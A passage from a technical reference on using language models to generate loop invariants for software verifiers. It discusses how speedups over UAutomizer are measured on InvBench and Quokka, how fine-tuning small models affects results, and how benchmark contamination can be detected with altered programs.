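A report should also give the success rates of the first answer, the average run and the best of several runs, all on the same programs. It should state what the feedback contained and the sampling temperature. Its totals for model calls, tokens, verifier calls and processor time should include failed runs. It should also say whether anyone corrected answers by hand, as Akhond and colleagues did with unbalanced parentheses.

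Papers should give the exact model version because the model can matter as much as the method. With GPT-4, LEMUR solved 7 tasks within 30 seconds that UAutomizer did not. When Wei and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5.2, that number rose to 15. Providers can also change a hosted model without changing its name, or withdraw it. Akhond and colleagues give a dated version, which at least identifies what they tested. *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* uses local models with ESBMC as the checker, which avoids the problem if the researchers keep the weights.

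The best protection against a hosted model being withdrawn is to publish every answer along with the checker's verdict. Other researchers could then calculate pass@k for any k up to the number of samples, or try a different checker or assembly method on the same answers.

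## Measuring time saved against verifiers without a language model

A correct and sufficient invariant from a language model may contribute nothing, because the verifier might have found the proof without it. UAutomizer alone could solve 709 of the 710 Quokka tasks that GPT-5.2 solved, so for someone who already runs UAutomizer, the model added one proof and any time it saved on the other 709 tasks.

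For InvBench, Wei and colleagues recorded how long UAutomizer took alone on each program, then measured whether the model's candidate invariant led to an answer sooner. The results depend heavily on which steps are timed and on the method of averaging.

### From one instance to a score

Suppose UAutomizer alone takes 60 seconds on a program, and a model takes 15 seconds to write a candidate invariant. Checking that the candidate is true takes 20 seconds, and proving the target assertion from it takes 10. The two checks run in parallel, so both finish within 20 seconds. The speedup is 60/20 = 3 if the clock starts when the candidate arrives, but 60/35, or about 1.7, if it starts when the model receives the program.

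Now suppose the baseline is 5 seconds and the other times stay the same. Using the model then takes seven times as long as running UAutomizer alone. But if UAutomizer starts on the original program when the model starts, the user has an answer after 5 seconds and can cancel the rest.

| | Baseline 60 s | Baseline 5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup of the model's route, without inference | 3 | 0.25 |
| Speedup of the model's route, with inference | 1.7 | 0.14 |
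| Waiting time with both routes side by side | 35 s | 5 s |
| Speedup with both routes side by side | 1.7 | 1 |

Pinto and colleagues call the shorter of the two times the virtual best solver, and its average over a test set the virtual best performance (VBP), where lower is better. If UAutomizer cannot prove the candidate, or the checks do not settle the target, the instance keeps its baseline time. VBP combines times recorded separately, so it assumes that the two routes would not slow each other down when run together.

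If these two instances were the whole test set, the usual metrics would come out as follows, with inference included:

- The share of instances sped up is 50%.
- The mean speedup among those is 1.7.
- The mean speedup over all instances is 1.4, counting an instance with no gain as 1.
- The VBP is 20 seconds, compared with 32.5 for UAutomizer alone.
- The number of extra instances solved depends on the time limit. It is one with a limit of 40 seconds and zero with a limit of 60.

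### InvBench in September 2025

OpenAI's o3 sped up verification of 32 of InvBench's 113 easy programs (28.3%). Hardly any model helped on the hard programs, even though longer proofs leave more time to save. A simple bound can be enough to shorten an easy proof, but on a hard program UAutomizer probably still has to find the difficult part itself.

A figure like 28.3% is also sensitive to inference time. In the later Quokka experiments, o3 took 8.1 seconds per answer on average. If that time is counted, o3 cannot speed up a program that UAutomizer solves in less than 8 seconds. Many easy programs are solved that quickly. Pinto and colleagues report no speedups for the easy instances they took from InvBench because each needs only about 6 seconds.

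Wei and colleagues reran LaM4Inv and Loopy on those tools' own suites and compared them with UAutomizer. After 600 seconds, UAutomizer had solved as many programs as LaM4Inv and slightly more than Loopy. UAutomizer had already reached its final total after 10 seconds, when LaM4Inv had solved only 144 programs.

The tools solved different programs, which the totals don't show. UAutomizer missed 13 programs that LaM4Inv solved and 40 that Loopy solved. Together, UAutomizer and LaM4Inv solved 312 of the 316 programs, and UAutomizer and Loopy solved 453 of the 469. This result is more useful than the tie for anyone who can run two tools at once. It doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the language model, though, because LaM4Inv relies on ESBMC and Loopy on Frama-C, and some of the extra programs may suit those verifiers better.

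### Quokka in April 2026

The version from April 2026 counts the tasks that each tool solves within a time limit and UAutomizer does not. All times include inference.

| Tool | 30 s | 60 s | 250 s | 350 s | 500 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaM4Inv | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Loopy | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Clause2Inv with GPT-4o mini | 14 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Clause2Inv with GPT-5.2 | 20 | 13 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
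| LEMUR with GPT-4 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| LEMUR with GPT-5.2 | 15 | 13 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Quokka with GPT-5.2, two examples in the prompt | 33 | 20 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Quokka with GPT-5.2, best-of-8 | 41 | 25 | 7 | 4 | 3 |

Best-of-8 solves 41 extra tasks at 30 seconds but only three at 500, because UAutomizer has had more time to solve the tasks itself, not because the candidates are worse. A task whose solving time drops from 40 seconds to 25 counts as extra only in the 30-second column, and one that drops from 25 seconds to 5 isn't counted in any column. Very few tasks could count as extra at 500 seconds, because the suite concentrates on tasks that UAutomizer can solve within 600.

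Quokka clearly leads the other tools at 30 and 60 seconds. At 250 and 350 seconds, LEMUR with GPT-5.2 ties with best-of-8. The differences at 500 seconds are too small to mean much, since UAutomizer's time varies from run to run and a task near the limit may finish in one run and time out in another.

The table also leaves out tasks that a verifier solves alone but a tool does not. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-5.2 and Quokka solved 681 tasks within 60 seconds, including 21 that UAutomizer did not. But UAutomizer alone solves at least 710 in that time, so replacing it with this version of Quokka would gain 21 tasks and lose at least 50. Running both in parallel would gain the 21 without losing any, if the machine has enough capacity.

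Of Quokka's three settings, best-of-8 finds the most extra proofs but has the worst average time. With a 500-second limit, and unsolved tasks counted at that limit, Quokka averaged 76.0 seconds with two examples, 105.1 with a single answer and no examples, and 143.8 with best-of-8. Best-of-8 either solved fewer tasks in total or took much longer on those it solved. Extra candidates should only make the earliest finish sooner, so the likely cause is competition between the 16 parallel verifier queries.

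On LEMUR's 47 hard programs, Quokka solved 19 within 30 seconds and LEMUR solved 4. By 500 seconds, Quokka's lead had narrowed to 24 to 20, as it solved nothing new after 250 seconds. LEMUR takes longer to reach a similar total because it checks its candidates one after another and queries the model again after a timeout.

Another version of the Quokka paper avoids time limits and counts tasks by the size of the speedup:

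| | At least 1.2 times as fast | At least twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| LEMUR | 39 | 22 |
| Quokka, one answer | 81 | 51 |
| Quokka, best-of-8 | 99 | not reported here |

Seven more candidates per task helped on 18 more tasks, raising the total from 81 (9.4% of the 866) to 99 (11.4%). This count includes a drop from 25 seconds to 5, and the threshold excludes small random differences.

### Why the two versions seem to disagree

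Pinto and colleagues conclude from the September 2025 results that verifiers with language models do not yet offer a significant advantage over tools like UAutomizer. In their 2026 abstract, Wei and colleagues report that Quokka consistently outperforms earlier verifiers that use a language model. Both can be true, because the claim about Quokka is a comparison with those earlier verifiers, not with UAutomizer.

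The experiments also differ. InvBench probably has a larger share of programs that take UAutomizer a long time. InvBench reports the share of programs sped up, while the April version reports extra tasks solved at several time limits, including short ones where a modest speedup can let a task finish in time. At 500 seconds the best result is three extra tasks out of 866, which fits the 2025 conclusion well.

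The models also changed. In Quokka, GPT-5.2 took about 1.1 seconds per answer and o3 took about 8.1. If UAutomizer needs 20 seconds on a program, the checks must finish within about 12 seconds for o3 to save any time. With GPT-5.2, they can take almost 19. A faster response can therefore raise the score even if the invariants are no better.

### Why correct candidates almost always count as solved

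The April version also reports how many candidates the verifier could prove. At 500 seconds, these numbers are almost the same as the numbers of solved tasks:

| Setup | Verified candidates | Solved in 60 s | Solved in 500 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, two examples | 764 | 730 | 763 |
| GPT-5.2, four examples | 756 | 721 | 754 |
| GPT-5.2, no examples | 710 | 681 | 710 |
| GPT-5.2, told to reason step by step | 639 | 609 | 638 |
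| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 431 | 414 | 429 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 419 | 402 | 417 |

Quokka can prove a target only if it has also proved the candidate, so nearly every solved task has a verified candidate. Because of how the tasks were chosen, UAutomizer also rarely fails to prove the target by itself within 500 seconds when the candidate is true but useless. The number solved at 500 seconds therefore measures how often the model writes something true that UAutomizer can prove, and gives very little information about whether the candidate helped.

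Longer answers explain only part of the drop with step-by-step reasoning. Wei and colleagues suggest that reasoning adds generation time without a matching gain in quality. But the number of verified candidates also fell, from 710 to 639, and slower generation doesn't explain that, because the limit for verifying a candidate applies only to the verifier. GPT-5.2 seems to have taken longer to generate candidates and also written fewer that could be proved.

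### Fine-tuning small models

A small model responds quickly and can run on the same machine as the verifier, so it might save time even if it solves fewer problems. Wei and colleagues had GPT-4o write practice programs and kept the 3,589 that UAutomizer could prove. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on the invariants that UAutomizer printed with its proofs. Over three random seeds, the number of tasks solved within 60 seconds rose from 400 to 413, with 95% confidence intervals of about 6 on either side, so the improvement is probably real but small. In the main run, training raised the number of extra tasks solved over UAutomizer within 60 seconds from five to seven. Within 500 seconds, there were no extra tasks before or after training.

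Pinto and colleagues blame the training data. UAutomizer's invariants are correct, but many are long lists of special cases. For the loop at the start of this reference, which adds 3 to x and subtracts 5 from y, UAutomizer's invariant has 21 cases and 603 characters. The equation 5x + 3y = 300 serves the same purpose in 18 characters and lets UAutomizer finish in half the time. A model trained on the long version could easily learn to list cases instead of finding an equation.

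Their method, WONDA, first cleans up the syntax automatically. A larger model, Kimi K2 Thinking, then proposes up to four shorter versions of each long invariant, and Pinto and colleagues keep those that UAutomizer can prove correct and sufficient. The final set has 7,284 examples. On the 123 hard instances, averaged over three runs, the results were:

| Model | Sped up | Mean speedup among those | VBP without inference | VBP with inference |
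|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (UAutomizer alone) | – | – | 193.0 s | 193.0 s |
| GPT-5.2 | 37.1% | 10.7 | 155.6 s | 163.4 s |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27.4% | 7.0 | 165.8 s | 167.6 s |
| Qwen3-80B | 21.4% | 9.5 | 169.5 s | 169.7 s |
| Qwen3-14B, original | 13.6% | 7.6 | 183.2 s | 183.6 s |
| Qwen3-14B, WONDA | 18.4% | 16.0 | 162.1 s | 162.9 s |
| Qwen3-4B, original | 11.1% | 8.9 | 185.6 s | 185.7 s |
| Qwen3-4B, WONDA | 24.7% | 12.4 | 165.5 s | 165.7 s |
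| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 5.4% | 3.7 | 186.3 s | 186.4 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B, WONDA | 18.4% | 11.3 | 168.9 s | 169.2 s |

The fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model more than doubles its share of sped-up instances and saves more time than Qwen3-80B, which is 20 times its size. The 14-billion-parameter model matches GPT-5.2 once the clock includes inference. (Its half-second lead means nothing, since its VBP varied between runs with a standard deviation of 8 seconds.)

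GPT-5.2's tie with the 14-billion-parameter model depends on how slowly GPT-5.2 responded. Inference adds 7.8 seconds to its VBP, averaged over all 123 instances. The extra time can only affect the 37.1% of instances that the model sped up, so it adds about 21 seconds to each of those on average. GPT-5.2's average response must have taken at least that long. In Quokka it took 1.1 seconds, possibly because the two groups used different reasoning settings. With Quokka's response time, GPT-5.2's VBP would be about 156 seconds, or roughly 7 seconds ahead of the 14-billion-parameter model.

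The effect of the training data also depends on the metric. When Pinto and colleagues trained five small models on UAutomizer's raw invariants, all five wrote fewer well-formed answers. Mistral-7B's share fell from 93.8% to 68.8%, and the share of instances it sped up fell from 7.3% to 6.5%. Yet VBP improved slightly for all five models (for Mistral, from 186.9 to 179.4 seconds including inference), although several of these time savings are within the variation between runs. The full method produces more well-formed answers and a better VBP than raw data for every model. The rewriting step contributes most of that improvement for the two mid-sized Qwen models, but for Llama-3.1-8B and the smallest Qwen model it improves VBP by only about a second or less over cleaned-up syntax.

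### A tenfold speedup that saves a fifth of the time

GPT-5.2's mean speedup of 10.7 seems inconsistent with a VBP that drops only from 193.0 to 155.6 seconds before inference. The 10.7 covers only the instances it sped up. Counting each of the others as a speedup of 1 gives a mean of about 4.6 over all 123 instances, but the total time shrinks by a factor of only 1.24.

A speedup ratio doesn't account for how long the original proof took. Cutting a 20-second proof to 2 seconds is a tenfold speedup but saves 18 seconds, while cutting a 500-second proof to 400 is a speedup of 1.25 but saves 100. A few very large ratios can also greatly raise the mean speedup. For example, the nested-loop division program went from 214 seconds to about 5, a speedup of almost 40.

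VBP on this set depends even more on the few unsolved instances. UAutomizer alone times out on 20 of the 123, and each counts as 600 seconds, so these 20 make up half of the total baseline time. GPT-5.2 solves two or three of them per run, and the fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model solves two to four. Even if a model cut the other 103 instances to zero seconds, VBP would still be about 98 seconds if these 20 timed out. The 123 instances also come from only 72 programs, so one program may account for several timeouts.

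The share of instances sped up can count random variation in running time as improvement. Pinto and colleagues count any time below the baseline as a speedup, however small the difference, and their baseline is the median of three runs. If a model always answers `true`, UAutomizer just repeats its baseline run, and the new run should be faster than the baseline median about half the time by chance. On the 103 instances that UAutomizer can solve, this would give about 51 speedups, or 42% of the whole set, which is higher than GPT-5.2's score of 37.1%.

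GPT-5.2's speedups are clearly not all noise, because its mean speedup is 10.7 and noise alone would produce a mean barely above 1. But the percentage of instances sped up should be reported together with the mean. Requiring a minimum speedup, such as Quokka's 1.2, would keep most of the noise from being counted as speedup.

### Hardware, parallel checks and the choice of baseline

Running the verifier on a faster machine can lower the measured speedup from a language model. In the example with a 60-second baseline, suppose the verifier's machine is twice as fast, while the model runs on its provider's servers and still takes 15 seconds. The baseline falls to 30 seconds and the slower check to 10, so the speedup is 30/25 = 1.2 instead of 1.7. On a machine half as fast as the original, it would be 120/55, or about 2.2. Two groups with different machines could therefore report quite different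 speedups for the same model, programs and verifier.

The speedup also depends on running the checks in parallel. If the two checks in the example ran one after the other, the model's route would take 45 seconds and the speedup would drop from 1.7 to 1.3. Running everything in parallel uses more computing power, though. UAutomizer works on the original program for 35 seconds before the model's route finishes, and the two checks add 30 seconds of verifier time. The user waits 25 seconds less, but the total verifier time rises from 60 seconds to 65.

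Pinto and colleagues give enough detail to repeat their setup, which used eight cores of an AMD server processor, an Nvidia L40S graphics card, 16 GB of memory for the verifier, and the UAutomizer release from SV-COMP 2025. VBP assumes that the original query and both checks can run at the same time at full speed, which is plausible on a machine like this one but less so on a laptop.

A weaker baseline verifier leaves more room for improvement. When Wei and colleagues replaced UAutomizer with ESBMC, the number of extra tasks solved with GPT-5.2 at 60 seconds rose from 21 to 30, but the total number solved fell from 681 to 450. Reporting only the extra tasks would make the weaker combination look better. At 500 seconds, the model added one task to each verifier's total.

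A fairer baseline would have the same computing power as the system with the model. If Quokka runs two queries at once, the baseline could run UAutomizer and ESBMC together, or UAutomizer with two different settings, and take whichever finishes first. This might reduce the measured time savings, because different verifiers are fast on different programs. However, the newest model in these timing experiments, GPT-5.2, dates from 2025, and a newer one could find stronger invariants. If it also reasons for longer before answering, it would have to save more verifier time to make up for the delay.

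## Contamination of public benchmarks

Newer models train on newer text, which may include the test programs and their invariants. A model could solve a Quokka task by working out the invariant or by reproducing one from its training data. It would score the same either way, so a high score alone does not establish contamination.

### What can leak

| What leaks | Where it is public | What a model could gain |
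|---|---|---|
| The program text | SV-COMP's and Code2Inv's repositories, the code releases of Quokka and LORIS | familiarity with the code, but no answer |
| An invariant for the program | papers, tools' published results, original source files | the answer itself |
| A near-duplicate | other suites, sometimes with an invariant | an answer that needs small changes |
| Fine-tuning data that overlaps with the test | the training sets used for Quokka and WONDA | practice on the same kind of problem |

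*Large Lemma Miners* (2025), a study of induction proofs for hardware, distinguishes between exposure to problems and exposure to their solutions. Some of its problems have been public long enough to be in the models' training data, but the paper reports no known published lemmas that would complete the proofs. It notes that some answers may be online for problems whose original task was closer to the paper's own. The same distinction matters for SV-COMP, where a model may have seen a program in training without seeing an invariant for it.

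The competition publishes its verifiers' witnesses as well as the program files. A witness lets a second tool re-check a result, and a witness for a proof can contain loop invariants. UAutomizer finds invariants as part of its proofs, and Quokka concentrates on programs that UAutomizer can solve, so the witness archives may well contain invariants for many of the 866 tasks. But a witness can also omit the useful invariant or make it hard to find in a long list of cases. Finding out how many answers are public would require matching the archives against the test programs.

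DafnyBench is a clearer case because its programs came mostly from GitHub and its developers removed the annotations, so the complete answers to many programs were online before the benchmark existed. Papers add more answers over time. Pinto and colleagues print the invariant for one of their test loops, a·y = b, and Li and colleagues released LORIS's evaluation results along with its 460 programs.

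Near-duplicates are harder to define. One Quokka program adds up 1 + 2 + … + y, and another adds up 1⁵ + 2⁵ + … + y⁵. Their code is almost identical apart from the exponent, the input's type and bounds, and the position of the assertion. The older nonlinear suite has a program for cubes. If x holds the sum, the invariants are:

- 2x = y² + y
- 4x = y⁴ + 2y³ + y²
- 12x = 2y⁶ + 6y⁵ + 5y⁴ − y²

All three are standard formulas for sums of powers, so a model could know them without having seen any of the programs. Most people would call that mathematical knowledge rather than contamination.

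The prompts in Akhond and colleagues' study give a rough idea of how much a near-duplicate can help. With ten answers per problem, GPT-4o solved 43% of the problems when the solved examples in the prompt were chosen with a text-similarity model, and 61% when they were chosen by comparing syntax trees. The solutions in the examples seem to matter more than the problems, because when the examples paired similar problems with failed invariants, GPT-4o solved 34% with 50 answers, compared with 40% without any examples.

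A model that has the answer may not use it. In an informal test on ten problems, Akhond and colleagues included a correct invariant in a prompt that asked the model to combine partial answers. The model gave 50 answers for each problem, and none matched that invariant.

### What the checker guarantees

If a model outputs 5x + 3y = 300 because it memorized the equation from a paper, the checker still has to prove that the equation is inductive and sufficient. It rejects an incorrectly recalled invariant like any other wrong guess, and an invariant that passes is a valid proof even if it was memorized. Memorization therefore doesn't matter to someone who only wants to verify this program.

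Contamination can make a benchmark score a poor predictor of performance on other programs. Suppose a model has memorized invariants for 40 of 100 test programs and can solve half of any programs it has not memorized. It scores 40 + 30 = 70, and all 70 proofs are valid, but it would solve only 50% of new programs.

Contamination affects a comparison less when both tools use the same model on the same programs. LORIS and Clause2Inv both ran with GPT-4.1 on the same programs, so both had access to whatever GPT-4.1 had memorised. Comparisons between models with different training data, or between a model and UAutomizer, lack this safeguard.

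### A direct test on Loopy's programs

Xu, Lawrence and colleagues (2025), in *RE-IMAGINE*, altered the programs from Kamath and colleagues' Loopy suite and compared models' scores before and after. They used five alterations:

- Junk Hint adds five variables with names like `junk_0` and updates them inside the loop.
- Junk No-Hint does the same, but the new names resemble the original ones.
- Read Original copies values from the original variables into the new ones.
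- Write Original adds an expression that always equals zero to the original variables.
- X-Original combines the previous two.

Here is how Write Original might change a loop that moves x into y one unit at a time (an illustration, not one of their programs):

```
while (x > 0) {
    x = x - 1 + (j + 1)*(j + 1) - j*j - 2*j - 1;
    y = y + 1;
    j = 3*j + 2;
}
```

The terms with j cancel, so x still decreases by 1 on each pass.

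Smaller models solved fewer programs with junk variables added. Scores dropped further when the names no longer marked the variables as junk, so the models were using names as clues. X-Original significantly reduced every model's success rate.

The drop is good evidence that irrelevant code confuses these models, but weak evidence about whether they had memorised the suite. Xu and colleagues chose alterations that keep the original invariant valid, because changing a program's values can leave it with no invariant that proves the assertion. A model that recognised an altered program could therefore still pass by recalling the original invariant. The altered programs are also longer, and X-Original requires some algebra from the model and from Frama-C, which may reject a few correct invariants when it runs out of time.

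Xu and colleagues came closer to testing memory in an experiment with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They changed the numbers in a question but kept the wording and the steps, so a remembered answer would usually be wrong. Most models had scored about 95% on the original questions, and nearly all lost around 10% on the changed ones. The search for this reference found no published experiment of this kind on an invariant suite, and none that used programs written after a model's training cutoff.

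### What renaming measures

Renaming every variable is the simplest way to alter a program, and many researchers treat a lower score on the renamed version as a sign of memorisation. *ALIAS* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on TLA+, a language for specifying how systems behave. The language model writes a specification from an English description, and a model checker then tests it.

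On 111 tasks, replacing names with random strings lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score from 28% to 18%. But the grading required exact names for certain constants and properties, and 78 of the task descriptions left out at least one of them. A model can guess a conventional name such as `TypeOK`, but not a random string. On those 78 tasks, the score fell from 11.3% to zero. Bisharat and colleagues then graded answers by behaviour instead, on the 90 tasks where this was possible. Opus 4.8 scored 38.4% with the original names and 35.3% with the random ones, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-5 scored 10.9% on both versions.

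They also ran an experiment in which they controlled what the models had seen. They split the tasks into two halves and fine-tuned one copy of each model on each half, so every task was familiar to one copy and new to the other. Graded by behaviour, the effects in percentage points were:

| | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from training on the task | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| Part of that gain lost after renaming | 3.3 | 3.6 |
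| Loss from renaming on unseen tasks | 4.9 | 1.3 |

Renaming lowered Qwen's score by 4.9 points on tasks it had never trained on. A researcher who didn't know what was in the training data could easily have mistaken this drop for a sign of memorisation. The second row shows the effect of memorisation itself, and its confidence interval includes zero for both models.

Invariant tests largely avoid the grading problem because the program in the prompt contains every variable name the model needs. Unfamiliar names still make the task harder, so a small drop in score after renaming would be inconclusive here too.

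Some alterations also fail to detect known contamination. For *RustMizan* (2026), a benchmark of security flaws in Rust code, researchers deliberately fine-tuned several open models on the test set and then ran them on three altered versions. Two kinds of alteration reduced the inflated scores, but contamination still strongly affected the results with the third, which used Rust-specific features. An alteration should therefore pass a trial like this before anyone relies on it to rule out contamination.

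### Whether the programs are simply easy

Most programs in the older suites are easy enough for a capable model to solve without having seen them before, which explains high scores more simply than contamination does. CLN2INV solved 91 of the 124 valid Code2Inv programs with learning switched off, and UAutomizer, which isn't trained on any data, solves 299 of LaM4Inv's 316 programs within ten seconds.

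LORIS's results also look more like problem solving than recall. With GPT-4.1, it solved 140 of its 445 programs only after feedback, even though it had five chances at a correct first answer for each. If GPT-4.1 had memorised the invariants for those 140 programs, at least some would probably have appeared in a first answer.

A model may have memorised an easy program that it could also solve. We can rarely tell from the answer whether the model recalled it or worked it out, since most people would write 5x + 3y = 300 for that loop. Reproducing something peculiar, such as UAutomizer's 603-character invariant for the same loop, would be much more suspicious if the model's fine-tuning data did not include UAutomizer's output.

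### Training programs made from SV-COMP

Researchers control part of a model's exposure to benchmark programs only when they fine-tune it. To make training data for Quokka, Wei and colleagues gave GPT-4o three SV-COMP programs at a time and asked it to write a new program inspired by them, not simply copy them. None of the seed programs was in the test set. UAutomizer then filtered the results, leaving 3,589 programs.

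This keeps the test files out of the prompts, but similar programs can still get in. One of Pinto and colleagues' test files, `cohendiv_ll_valuebound50_6.c`, has inputs that go up to 50, and its name suggests that SV-COMP has versions with other bounds. If a version with a bound of 20 were a seed, a·y = b would be the useful invariant for both the seed and the test file. GPT-4o may also have trained on SV-COMP, in which case it could write something close to a test program even though that program was never among its seeds.

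Wei and colleagues report no comparison between the generated programs and the test set. To check for overlap, one could replace all variable names and constants with placeholders, look for matching code, and separately score the test programs that have a close match. A stricter method would group related programs before splitting the data and keep each group entirely in either the training set or the test set.

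In Quokka, fine-tuning raised the number of verified candidates only from 419 to 431, so overlap between the fine-tuning data and the benchmark could account for at most those 12 additional candidates.

Pinto and colleagues trained and tested WONDA on the InvBench team's released data, and their gains are larger. Their intermediate versions help to explain the gain for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model:

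| Training data for Qwen3-4B | Proved correct |
|---|---|
| None | 22.8% |
| UAutomizer's raw invariants | 29.3% |
| The same with cleaned-up syntax | 33.1% |
| Rewritten and re-verified invariants | 44.4% |

All three training sets, including the raw data, start from the same programs, so exposure to those programs is unlikely to explain the last 11 points by itself. Overlap could still contribute, because a short invariant for a near-duplicate program is easier to reuse than a long one.

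King and Koutavas's fine-tuning method makes the choice of split especially important. They take a verified program, alter its invariant, and keep the altered version if the verifier rejects it, so one program can yield many training examples. A random split of these examples would put the same program, and probably much of its invariant, in both the training and the test data. The data therefore has to be split by program.

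### New programs and training dates

Newly written problems can avoid contamination until a later model trains on the published benchmark. Bursuc and colleagues say that their vericoding benchmark, in which the model writes both code and proof, includes 6,174 new problems. But a new formal specification can still describe a familiar task.

A related method compares a model's scores on problems published before and after its training cutoff. *VarBench* (2024) reports that Roberts and others (2023) found substantially lower scores on programming problems from Codeforces and Project Euler published after the cutoff. Newer problems might just be harder, so a drop is convincing evidence of contamination when it is sudden and its date differs between models to match their cutoffs.

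SV-COMP would suit such a test. Its C collection grew by 3,049 tasks between the 2025 and 2026 editions, and the repository's history shows when each file was added. Researchers would need to exclude new versions of old programs.

Many papers on invariant generation do not discuss contamination. Li and colleagues' section on threats to validity covers the narrow range of programs, errors in translating the model's reasoning, random variation and the choice of baselines. Akhond and colleagues discuss prompt quality, hardware, the solver and their manual corrections. Neither mentions contamination, although both studies use public programs. The omission does not show whether their scores are inflated.

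### A paired test

A better test would change each program so that the old invariant no longer works but an equally simple one does. The first example in this reference starts with x = 0 and y = 100, and each pass adds 3 to x and subtracts 5 from y. Replace y with u = y + 7 throughout:

```
x = 0; u = 107;
while (u > 7) {
    x = x + 3;
    u = u - 5;
}
assert(x > u - 7);
```

Every state of the old program corresponds to exactly one state of the new one, so substituting u − 7 for y turns any proof for the old program into a proof for the new one, as long as the variables are mathematical integers. The invariant 5x + 3y = 300 becomes 5x + 3u = 321. A model that recalls the old equation and only changes the variable name gets 5x + 3u = 300, which is false on entry.

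Other changes to the same program test different things:

| Change | New invariant | What happens to the recalled answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rename x and y to p and q | 5p + 3q = 300 | works after renaming |
| Add junk variables | 5x + 3y = 300 | still works |
| Shift y by 7 | 5x + 3u = 321 | false on entry |
| Start y at 140, add 2 to x, subtract 7 from y | 7x + 2y = 280 | false on entry |

The last change could make the assertion false, so someone has to check that it still holds. It does here, because y ≤ 0 and 7x ≥ 280 at exit, so x ≥ 40.

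Before testing a model, researchers should run the converted invariants through the checker. If it accepts the original invariant in a second but times out on the converted one, the change has made the problem harder to check and the pair is useless. Researchers can also compare UAutomizer's time on both versions to test whether the difficulty has stayed about the same.

Each model then gets both versions, with the same prompt and number of attempts. Suppose a model solves 30 programs only in the original form and 10 only in the altered form. If both versions were equally hard for the model, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 450 tests. Programs it solves in both forms or in neither do not affect this calculation.

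Even then, the drop could come from the alteration itself. The researchers should make the same changes to programs written after the model's training cutoff and subtract the drop on those. If the model's score falls six percentage points on the public programs and five on the new ones, at most one point could be due to memorization. With an open-weight model, they could instead copy Bisharat and colleagues' design and fine-tune the model on half of the programs.

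A model that has memorised the whole suite may also show no drop, if it can solve the altered programs anyway. In that case its score on the originals did not depend on memory.

Wrong answers can also be evidence of contamination. A model that makes an ordinary mistake on the shifted program could produce almost any wrong constant. If it repeatedly answers 5x + 3u = 300, when neither 300 nor the original starting value of 100 appears in the code, it is very likely recalling the original program.
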